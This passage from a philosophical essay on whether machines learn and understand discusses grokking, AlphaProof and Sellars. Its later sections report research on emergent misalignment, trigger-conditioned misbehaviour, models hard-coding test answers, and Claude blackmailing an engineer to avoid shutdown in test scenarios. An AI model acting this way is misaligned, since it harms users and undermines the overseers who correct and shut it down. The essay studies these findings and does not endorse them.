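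His classmate follows the same steps and can say why they work. The 8 stands for eight hundreds. Sharing them among six gives one hundred each and leaves two hundreds, which are the same as twenty tens. With the five tens already there, she has twenty-five tens to share. At each step she shares out what she can and changes the rest into smaller units, so none of the original amount is lost.

A teacher now asks both pupils to divide 7 hours and 12 minutes by 4. Each share gets 1 hour, with 3 hours left over. The pupil who knows only the steps may write the 3 in front of the 12, divide 312 by 4 and get 78 minutes. His classmate knows that writing the digits side by side worked because ten of each unit made one of the next, but an hour has sixty minutes. She changes the 3 hours into 180 minutes, adds the 12, divides 192 by 4 and correctly gets 48 minutes.

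The time problem is better evidence than an explanation would be, because the boy could have memorised the speech about hundreds and tens along with the steps. Hills's fourth and sixth abilities, which concern new cases, are the hardest to fake. They are also a matter of degree, since the list sets no limit on how different a "similar" case may be.

Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities amount to more than knowledge. Emily Sullivan argued that knowing a fact already takes abilities of this kind. Kunihisa Morita replies that a true belief reached by luck doesn't count as knowledge, whereas luck in how a person came to understand something seems not to matter as long as she now has the ability. If Morita is right, learning by predicting text or maximising a reward doesn't by itself prevent a machine from understanding. A sceptic would have to show that the machine lacks one of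 the abilities, or deny that machines have the beliefs that Hills also requires.

The absence of any feeling of insight wouldn't settle the matter either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt argues that a person can have the "aha!" experience without understanding, or understand without having the experience. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, found good evidence that the feeling is misleading. People rated their understanding of zips, flush toilets and other everyday devices lower after trying to write out how the devices worked.

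### The "real learning" argument

In 2018 Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel used a very strict standard to argue that machine learning is not real learning. Their starting example, as reported in the technology magazine Information Age, is a student who comes home and tells a parent that she has learned the factorial function, written n!, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n (4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24). The parent checks whether she really has by giving her questions and homework problems. They say teachers of mathematics have tested learning this way since Euclid.

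These are the strict mathematical critics whom Kodelja discusses, and they draw their three conditions from this practice. Their argument runs:

1. An agent has really learned a function f only if it understands the formal definition of f, can produce f(x) for every natural number x, and can prove that those values are correct.
2. No existing form of machine learning meets all three conditions.
3. So no existing form of machine learning is real learning.

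Read literally, the condition about values rules out everyone, since there are infinitely many natural numbers and no student will live long enough to work out the factorial of a number with a hundred digits. Presumably the condition requires only that she have a procedure that would give the right value for any number if she had enough time and paper. The demand for a proof is harder to relax. Most adults can multiply 47 by 86 on paper, but few could prove that their method always gives the right product, so by this standard most of them have not really learned multiplication.

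Animals also sometimes fail to understand why a method works. In *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave four monkeys a clear tube with a treat inside and a trap in the middle of its floor. A monkey that pushed the treat with a stick from the wrong end lost it down the trap. One of the four learned to push from the correct end. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything, she still avoided it. She seems to have learned which end to use without understanding what the trap did, but it would be odd to say that she had learned nothing.

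(Even this result doesn't prove that she lacked understanding. In *Methodological-Conceptual Problems in the Study of Chimpanzees' Folk Physics*, Silva, Page and Silva (2005) reported that adult humans also tended to avoid a trap that could not affect the outcome. Avoiding it costs nothing.)

Bringsjord and colleagues can reply that their definition concerns mathematics and other formal sciences, where proof is the normal test. Their first premise is much more plausible with this limit, but it then covers only what Kodelja calls the highest form of human learning. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, set a much lower standard even for functions. They hold that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it, which requires correct values but not proof or understanding.

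The critics also weaken their own case when they move from mathematics to creative writing. In a passage that Information Age quotes, they say that to become a writer one must write stories over and over, learning each time from the reaction and from analysis of that reaction. They found this hard to imagine even in the machine learning of the future. Yet developers now routinely have language models write answers, collect people's reactions and use them to adjust the models. One can doubt that adjusting weights amounts to learning from an analysis, but the critics don't ask for a proof here, so their standard for real learning has changed with the subject.

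Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues reject learning that ends in a set of numbers without an argument, but they do not object to machines as such. Their *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2020) describes a way for an agent to learn "from nothing" by deductive and inductive reasoning, in steps that a machine can verify. An earlier version of that work, which Kodelja also quotes, requires a learner to have a justification that it can express and others can inspect.

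### Machines that write proofs

Bringsjord and colleagues offered a calculus textbook exercise as an example of what no learning machine could do. It asks for a proof that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3. The proof is short. The gap between 4x − 5 and 7 is 4(x − 3), so keeping x within ε/4 of 3 keeps the gap smaller than any chosen margin ε. Today's language models do this exercise easily, but they have read many textbooks that contain it or a similar one, so new problems make a better test.

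Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted such problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The designers first trained a network on text, computer code and proofs people had written in Lean. They then used a language model to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. It learned by reinforcement, and its reward depended on whether Lean accepted the result.

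For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 points matched a silver medallist's. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single problem. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations and trained on them before it succeeded.

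Machines have since written proofs in research mathematics, and some of these proofs now exist in Lean, which checks them by computer. A proof written only in ordinary mathematical prose may still contain errors that nobody has noticed.

These systems can meet the demand for a proof. Suppose one of them writes a program that computes n! by starting with 1 and multiplying by 1, then by 2, and so on up to n. At the start the program holds 1, which is 0!. If it holds k! after k multiplications, the next one gives k! × (k + 1), which is (k + 1)!. It therefore holds n! after n multiplications, whatever n is. A system that writes this argument in Lean has both a procedure for computing any value and a proof that the procedure is correct for all of them.

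That success covers only statements that someone can express in a formal language and that the system manages to prove. Neither an image classifier nor a person can prove that a photograph shows a cat, because "cat" has no formal definition. AlphaProof also can't prove that its choice of a next step is a good one, and Lean checks only the finished proof. So the second premise, that no machine learning meets the conditions, may have been true of every system in 2018, but a critic can no longer defend it by saying that machines don't produce proofs.

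The critics can still object that the agent must understand the definition. Lean guarantees only that a proof follows from the definitions as written. If the person translating a problem leaves out a condition and makes it trivial, AlphaProof will prove the trivial version, whereas a student might ask whether there was a misprint. A general language model might ask too, and can restate the definition, give examples and answer questions about it. Bringsjord and colleagues thought "understanding" too murky to rest their case on and proposed replacing it with performance on test questions. A machine that passes the tests would then meet their requirement, unless there is some reason to distrust the tests for machines when we trust them for people.

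Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) argue in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* that a machine can solve a problem by following steps, which it can infer from data without understanding what the data or the task means. Since describing those steps explains everything the machine does, they argue, we don't need to credit it with understanding. They are right that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, as the boy with his memorised division shows. But their argument from explanation could also be used to deny that people understand. A full account of the cells in a mathematician's brain might explain every line she writes without mentioning understanding, yet nobody would conclude that she has none. To find out what a machine has acquired, researchers have to look at which steps it follows and how well they work on new cases.

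### A network that learned clock arithmetic

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This kind of sum is called modular addition, and the clock can have any number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing.

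The network soon got all the practice sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it became almost perfect on the sums it had never seen. Researchers call such a late improvement *grokking*. The training also penalised large weights, which favoured a more compact solution over a long list of memorised answers.

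Nanda and colleagues worked out what had replaced the list. The network placed each number a at a point on a circle, which it represented by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that fixes how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. It then combined the points for a and b with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

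which amounts to turning through one angle and then through the other. Finally it gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore the others, because some wrong answer always lies just 1/113 of a turn away and scores about 0.998. The network used five circles, each with a different k, and added up the scores. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle scores much lower on others. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, its performance collapsed, but removing the other frequencies did no harm. They also found that the circular method had been growing steadily while the network still seemed only to memorise, and that the sudden improvement came when the memorised answers faded.

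This is strong evidence against the claim that networks can only store examples. The network learned a procedure that works, for a mathematical reason, on sums that were not in its training data. In this it is like the boy who knows the steps of long division, rather than a child who has memorised that 852 ÷ 6 is 142. But unlike the boy's classmate, the network can't explain anything, and it was the researchers who found out why its method works. It also can't handle a clock with 114 hours, because training gave it no way to represent one.

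It is also a tiny network with one task, so what it learned may not be typical. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a slightly different design learned another procedure for the same sums. But *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports wave-like representations of numbers in language models trained on ordinary text, so the method is not limited to tiny networks.

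### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the planets well has discovered what moves them. The history of astronomy suggested the question. Kepler could describe the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force that pulls any two bodies together,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

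where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

The researchers simulated solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of correct examples to give the force on a planet, and looked for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. If the network had been relying on something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right.

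The model did badly, and the formulas were nonsense, full of sines and cosines where Newton's law has a simple square. They also changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The search did not cause these bad formulas, because it found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

The experiment shows clearly that excellent prediction is possible without the law that explains it, but it is weaker evidence that the network understood nothing about orbits. Nobody had trained the network on forces, and it could predict well without them, as Kepler did. A planet's path also reveals its acceleration much better than the force on it, since a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same orbit. And brief extra training may fail to reveal something the network contains.

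A false theory can still give some understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports an argument by Catherine Elgin about Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the Earth moves in a circle round the Sun. His theory was still an advance on the one it replaced, and most people would say that he understood the planets better than his predecessors did. The network could deserve similar credit even if its law were incorrect. But Copernicus applied one theory to all the planets, whereas the formulas from the network varied with the sample. That variation counts against the network more than its failure to match Newton does.

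### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Unlike these networks, language models can explain things, and they usually give a good account of topics like long division or gravity. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether models that could explain a concept could also use it. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

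The paper argues that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner chooses questions that reveal those misunderstandings. If machines misunderstand in other ways, they may pass the exam without understanding the subject. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that the word did not rhyme.

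The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example of the concept or edit a text so that it became one. When they had to tell examples from non-examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 55 per cent because the researchers doubled the share of errors, so that guessing, which would get half of these questions right, would have a failure rate of 100 per cent.

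To show that machines misunderstand in a way that people don't, researchers would also need to have people define the same concepts and do the same tasks, but the main results are for models only. Many students can define a sunk cost and still commit the fallacy in the next question. The rhyming failure may also be partly because models receive text as fragments of words, without their sounds. All seven models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

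The argument about exams is more convincing than the numbers. It explains why a critic might accept a student's answers as proof that she understands a definition but reject the same answers from a machine. In Hills's terms, a model that defines a concept and misapplies it can explain the concept but lacks the ability to deal with similar cases. Tests for machines therefore need to put more weight on new cases, like the time problem given to the pupils, than ordinary exams do.

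### Understanding in degrees

If understanding consists of several abilities, a machine can have some and lack others. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose three levels of understanding and connect each to something researchers can look for inside a model.

*Conceptual understanding* is the lowest level. A model has it when it forms an internal feature that links the different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name in several languages and descriptions of the bridge that never name it. With *understanding of the state of the world*, a model also connects these features into facts and keeps track of changes. *Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that generates many facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. The clock-arithmetic network is an example of principled understanding,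 since one procedure replaced thousands of separate answers.

Evidence about the middle level can be hard to interpret. Researchers have trained models only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then tell from a model's internal activity which player held each square. This suggests that the model tracks the state of the board. But when Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further on new tasks about the board, the models tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. A model may therefore contain information about the whole board and still rely mostly on the part that helps it predict the next move.

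A more basic difficulty is that a compact mechanism accounts for both the boy's and the girl's correct answers in long division. Principled understanding, the top level, as Beckmann and Queloz define it, therefore does not yet amount to grasping why a method works. They could reply that sums on a clock wrap round because the hours lie on a circle, so the network's circles represent the fact that makes its method succeed.

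The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a vehicle of understanding from something that understands. A good map of Manhattan is a vehicle because someone can use it to grasp how the streets connect, but the map itself does not understand Manhattan. The circles could also be a vehicle. In the small network, only the calculation that produces the answer uses them. In a large language model, other parts might use such a mechanism to explain a sum, detect a mistake or solve a different problem, and then it would be much more natural to say that the model understood.

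Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models often run several mechanisms side by side, some principled and some rough, which people do not seem to do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

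That answer is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, but it is a false account of why the model's own method works. The model could not have used it to predict where that method would go wrong. People are in a similar position with many of their skills. Someone who catches a ball may explain the catch with physics she learned at school, though she used none of it to decide where to run.

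## Understanding what one is learning for

Anna and Ruth are apprentices in a joinery workshop, and both are learning to cut dovetails, the fan-shaped joints at the corners of old drawers. Anna can explain that the joint holds because the tails are wider at the end than at the base, so they can't slide out when somebody pulls on the drawer. But the workshop fastens all its own drawers with screws, and she has no idea why her teacher makes her practise dovetails, which he uses to teach accurate sawing. Ruth wants to restore antique furniture and knows she will need the joint every week, but she can't explain why it resists a pull.

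Anna understands why the method works, and Ruth understands what the learning is for. A machine could explain its method and handle every new case, as Anna might, and still not understand why it should acquire the ability. Some philosophers think this would be enough to show that it had not learned in the full sense.

### Conforming to a pattern and following a rule

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars began "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) with a puzzle. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, one must understand it, and a rule is a sentence in some language. A learner would therefore need a second language to understand the rules of the first, a third to understand the rules of the second, and so on, so nobody could begin.

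Sellars escaped the regress by describing something between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it. A toddler who happens to push a chess knight two squares forward and one to the side merely conforms, because the move is legal but the rules of chess play no part in why he made it. A chess player who knows how knights move, and moves hers that way in order to comply, obeys the rule. *Pattern-governed* behaviour lies between these. It happens because of a pattern, although the individual has no conception of that pattern. Sellars's example was the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to food. Each turn and wiggle occurs because it is part of a dance that, as a whole, helped earlier colonies survive, but no bee needs a plan of the dance.

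Learning can have the same result as evolution here. Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars traces pattern-governed behaviour to a propensity that "has been selectively reinforced", while propensities to break the pattern have died out.

This nearly describes reinforcement learning. When MENACE, the matchbox machine, blocks an opponent's row, it has no concept of a row, but the results of earlier games have made that move more likely. A simple reinforcement learner therefore belongs in Sellars's middle category. Its designers understand the rules of the game and arrange the rewards accordingly, much as adults who know the rules of their language shape a child's speech before the child knows any rules.

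Language models are harder to classify. If a user tells a model to answer every question in exactly four words, it will usually do so, and it would have used five if she had asked for five. Because its behaviour depends on a statement of the rule, it looks much more like obeying than anything MENACE does. Whether the model also intends to comply depends on whether it has goals. But following a rule in a conversation is different from learning for a reason. In training, the procedure adjusts the weights by the same arithmetic whether or not the model could describe the adjustment's purpose.

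### The argument that learners must see the point

Put as strongly as possible, the argument against machines is:

1. To learn in the full sense is to acquire a capacity as something worth having.
2. Nobody can acquire a capacity in that way without grasping the point of acquiring it.
3. A trained machine grasps no such point. Its new capacities have a cause, which its trainer set up, but the machine has no reason of its own to acquire them.
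4. So a trained machine does not learn in the full sense.

Several philosophers offer support for the premises, though none puts the argument in quite this form. Kodelja quotes Hamlyn's remark that even rote learning requires an understanding of what is going on, but this supports only a weaker version of the second premise. Anna understands what is going on, in that she knows this is a lesson and that she is supposed to get better at cutting dovetails, but she still doesn't know what the lesson is for.

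R. S. Peters, who edited the book in which Hamlyn's remark appeared, set a stricter standard. In *Ethics and Education* (1966), he held that education passes on something worthwhile to people who come to care about it, and that it excludes methods that bypass the learner's awareness and willingness. By this standard, a recording that taught a sleeping pupil French verbs would not educate him. But Peters's criteria can't simply serve as a definition of learning. He was defining education, which he contrasted with training, and a pupil who woke up knowing the verbs would presumably have learned them.

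Sebastian Rödl and Andrea Kern give a better argument for the second premise, although their books are mainly about action and knowledge. In *Self-Consciousness* (2007), Rödl argues that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and that this knowledge is part of the action, not an observation of it. In *Sources of Knowledge* (2017), Kern treats knowing as the exercise of a rational capacity and thinks that anyone with such a capacity must have some understanding of it. Practising seems to fit this account. A violinist working on a scale slows down, repeats the notes she missed and stops when the scale sounds right. She does this because she knows that she is practising and what she is practising for. Without that knowledge, the same movements would not count as practising.

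The example shows that learning on purpose requires some grasp of the purpose. But people also learn a great deal without meaning to. They pick up the accent of a new town, find out which of the neighbours' dogs bites, and remember the tune of an advertisement without seeing any point in learning it.

The phrase "worth having" in the first premise is also ambiguous. Suppose a boy learns his Latin verbs only to stay out of detention. If avoiding detention is enough to make the verbs worth having, he meets the premise's condition, but the condition is very weak. If he has to value the verbs for themselves, he hasn't learned them in the full sense even when he can recite every one, and neither have most pupils in most subjects. The weaker reading is more plausible.

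The third premise contrasts a reason with a mere cause, but a person's reason for learning can itself be one of the causes, along with a teacher and changes in the brain. If Ruth found out that the restorer she hopes to work for mends only chairs with other kinds of joint, she might stop practising dovetails and ask for different lessons. Q-learning has no such reason among its causes, since the learner can't decide that the skill is useless and leave. The third premise is therefore true of simple reinforcement learners. Language models need separate treatment, because the text they train on can include a statement of purpose.

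### Infants learning to talk

The hardest case for the argument is a one-year-old learning her first words. She could hardly know why she is learning a language, because the reasons (that speech will let her make promises, ask about the past or go to school) involve concepts she will acquire only by learning to talk. If the argument is right, she isn't learning in the full sense. Yet few people ever learn anything more impressive than a first language, and all their later learning for reasons depends on it.

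An infant does want things, and may say "milk" to get milk. Infants also copy only some of an adult's actions, which suggests they have some sense of what an action is for. But wanting milk is a reason to say a word, not to acquire a vocabulary and a grammar. A child who says "goed" at three and "went" at five has improved without trying to master the past tense.

One reply is that the infant's learning counts because other people are bringing her into the practice of giving reasons. In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell wrote that human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers through their upbringing, above all by learning a language, which carries a tradition about what is a reason for what. David Bakhurst developed this view in *The Formation of Reason* (2011). Parents treat babble as if it meant something. They ask a small child why she hit her brother and suggest an answer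 when she has none, and in time she gives reasons and asks for them herself. Peters similarly thought that children come to moral reasoning by first acquiring habits.

This reply gives up the second premise, because it counts the infant as a learner even though she doesn't grasp the point of learning. Lacking that grasp is then not enough to exclude a machine. Developers also correct chatbots, train them on text full of reasons and respond to their answers as meaningful, and the chatbots end up producing reasons. A defender can answer that the child comes to understand reasons while the chatbot only produces the sentences. That may be right, but it is a claim about understanding in general, and requiring learners to see the point of learning does not support it.

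The reply also makes an infant's status as a learner depend on her future. Suppose two infants learn the same ten words in the same way, and one of them dies before she is old enough to give reasons. It would be strange to say that only the survivor had been learning. A defender can point out that both belong to a species whose members normally come to reason, but then species membership decides who is learning, rather than anything the learner grasps.

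Alternatively, the defender can limit the argument to mature learners. An adult thinking of learning Spanish can ask whether it is worth her evenings. An infant can't, so on this view the argument doesn't apply to infants. This reply has fewer drawbacks, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that machines do not learn as adults do at their most deliberate. Machines might still learn as infants do, and infants acquire whole languages. The limit also has to apply to a way of learning rather than an age, because adults still pick up accents and tunes without deliberating.

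The limited version is better. It describes a real advantage Ruth has over any Q-learner, because she can choose what to learn, judge when she knows enough and give up a skill she no longer needs. It doesn't support the claim that machines don't learn at all.

### The same code for a different purpose

A person's purpose can also affect what they learn from a lesson. A trainee locksmith and a trainee burglar may practise the same movements on the same lock, but only the burglar learns to break into houses. Experiments on language models have found what seems to be a similar effect.

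In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took finished language models and trained them further, or *fine-tuned* them, on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

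Betley and colleagues then kept the assistant's code the same and changed only the users' messages, which now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. One user, for example, taught secure coding and needed flawed programs to show students. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request provided a possible explanation for the assistant's behaviour other than an intent to harm.

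The comparison is good because the code was the same in both sets, but it doesn't show what the models learned from the requests. To investigate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples and then wrapped ordinary questions in similar language. The user said he was preparing materials for a class, asked something unrelated, and added that this was for legitimate purposes only. The models gave almost no misaligned answers without the wrapping, but an average of 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned with it. For example, a model asked in this way for its thoughts on gender roles might reply that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code behaved well with and without the wrapping.

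A person who had written flawed programs for a teacher would see no reason to insult women when a teacher asked about something else. The models had apparently learned to misbehave when a message resembled a classroom request. The result didn't hold for GPT-4o, which was trained on the same classroom examples but gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time when questions were framed as classroom requests.

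### Asking for the behaviour one does not want

In 2025 two research groups turned this kind of effect into a training technique, *inoculation prompting*. If training examples contain unwanted behaviour, the developer adds a request for that behaviour, or a description of it, to each example. When people later use the model without the added text, it shows much less of the behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both traits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model went back to English without that line, but still often wrote in capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often wrote in Spanish. The researchers then added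 "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it almost stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on solutions that cheated. Each solution passed the single test shown in the problem by hard-coding the answer, and failed on other inputs. During training, they added a line asking for code that worked only on the test provided. They tried four such lines, and with two of them the model wrote more correct solutions after this training than before it. The technique also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

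Tan and colleagues think the added line works because it makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. This explanation doesn't involve a purpose, and the arithmetic of supervised learning makes it plausible. If the model gives the next piece of text in an example the probability *p*, the usual training rule raises that text's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. Without the added line, the model might give a piece of malicious text a probability of 0.01, so the increase is proportional to 0.99. If the line raises the probability to 0.9, the increase is proportional to only 0.1, and there is less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

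### A purpose or only a cue

These results could mean that the models are sensitive to what the behaviour in an example is for, as the trainee locksmith is. Or the models may connect the behaviour with whatever text comes before it, whether or not that text states a purpose.

The content of the added line matters, which favours the first reading. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo line, worded much like one that worked, that told the model it wrote code for users but did not mention errors. It had no protective effect. In the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much less well than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues also suggest, much as Betley and colleagues did, that a model detects ill intent in the insecure code and that the added line gives it another explanation for the code.

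Other results are difficult to fit to that reading. The line that worked so well on insecure code called the assistant malicious and evil, which is hardly a respectable purpose, yet it protected the model much as the classroom request did. Among the best lines that Wichers and colleagues found was not an instruction at all but a worked example of cheating, and an example states no purpose. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct statement about speaking Spanish. (A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.)

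Dubiński and colleagues produced the same kind of effect without adding any line. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison, and all the poisoned ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt from a user bored on a road trip was changed to say he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Nobody had given the model a reason for poisoning fish dishes, so the topic alone confined the behaviour.

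A model that relied on the meaning of a purpose should also behave differently when a prompt negates it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with examples that led GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. Each training example carried the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the line removed, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without it. Putting the line back brought the figure close to 100 per cent. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also raised it, though less and very unevenly. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to 90 per cent in some models and left it at zero in others. With a different training line, only prompts very close to that line brought the persona back.

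Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark off the bad behaviour, but prompts that negated the marked description often still set it off. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a version of the technique that leaks less. Even so, when the researchers tested it on harmful advice with six kinds of prompt that did not ask for such advice, the prompts structured like the training line produced the most harmful advice.

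The wording of a prompt only partly predicts how often a model misbehaves, however. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad advice with the line about a malicious, evil assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training line restored. The researchers then tried many other prompts and recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered. The model tended to misbehave more often when this activity was closer to its activity on the training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. For similarity between the prompts' texts, it was only 0.67. In the larger model the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

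So the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt predicts its behaviour better than the prompt's wording does. That activity might represent something like a request to do harm, or it might be a learned trigger with no such content. The correlations don't show which, and they probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Kwon and colleagues used the layer where the correlation was highest.

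Overall, the evidence favours a modest form of the second reading. The models respond to the meaning of the added text, since the placebo didn't work as well as the real line. But they don't use a stated purpose to work out where the behaviour belongs, as a person who understood the purpose could. Some of this failure may come from the training method. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself, rather than another model's, harmless and opposite versions of the training line no longer caused any misalignment. The exact line still did in 11.6 per cent of answers.

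A better test would keep the wording of the requests as similar as possible and vary only the purpose. Users in one set of requests might want flawed code for a lesson on repairing it, while users in the other might want it for breaking into a hospital's computers. If the two sets led to different behaviour elsewhere, and the difference remained when new prompts expressed the same purposes in other words, the first reading would be much stronger.

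Even then, the purpose would be the wrong one for the argument about learning. The teacher's message explains why he wants insecure code, but not why the model should acquire the capacity to write it. A model could understand the request perfectly and still, like Anna, have no idea what its training was for.

### Giving a model reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to tell them what their training is for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and it plays a part in Claude's training. They try to give reasons for its few absolute rules, because they want Claude to understand the reasoning and "ideally agree" with it.

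Askell and colleagues also expect explained rules to generalise better. They fear that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the user, would teach it more broadly that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person it is talking to. This is a hypothesis, and the constitution offers no experiment to support it.

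Other Anthropic researchers have tested something close to it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in invented scenarios that tempted it, for example with a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It did so 22 per cent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted, the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

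They then generated new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, and deleted the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed why. Training on them cut the rate to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples did just as well, although in these the user faced the moral dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

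Two sets of examples with the same correct choices had very different effects, and the main planned difference between them was the reasoning. This is better evidence than the inoculation studies provide that reasons can change what a model acquires, because the improvement carried over from giving advice to taking action. A more ordinary explanation is that a model trained on answers that discuss ethics will produce more text about ethics when a temptation comes up, and this text may steer it away from blackmail. Training on equally long explanations with no bearing on the choice would be a useful comparison. The reasons in the examples are also reasons for acting well in a scenario, and only indirectly reasons for becoming a model that acts well.

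Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without absorbing it. They trained experimental models on documents about the constitution and found that the models that recalled it best also tended to give answers that fit it better and to blackmail less often. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content to some extent. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a schoolboy may know why his school teaches Latin without sharing the school's view of it.

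Agreement is harder to test than recall, because training that gives a model reasons also makes it more likely to say it accepts them. Upbringing has the same effect on children. But a pupil who comes to reject the reasons for a lesson can stop paying attention and so learn less. A model's objections to its training, however good, would not by themselves stop the procedure from adjusting its weights.

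## Whether learning requires a goal

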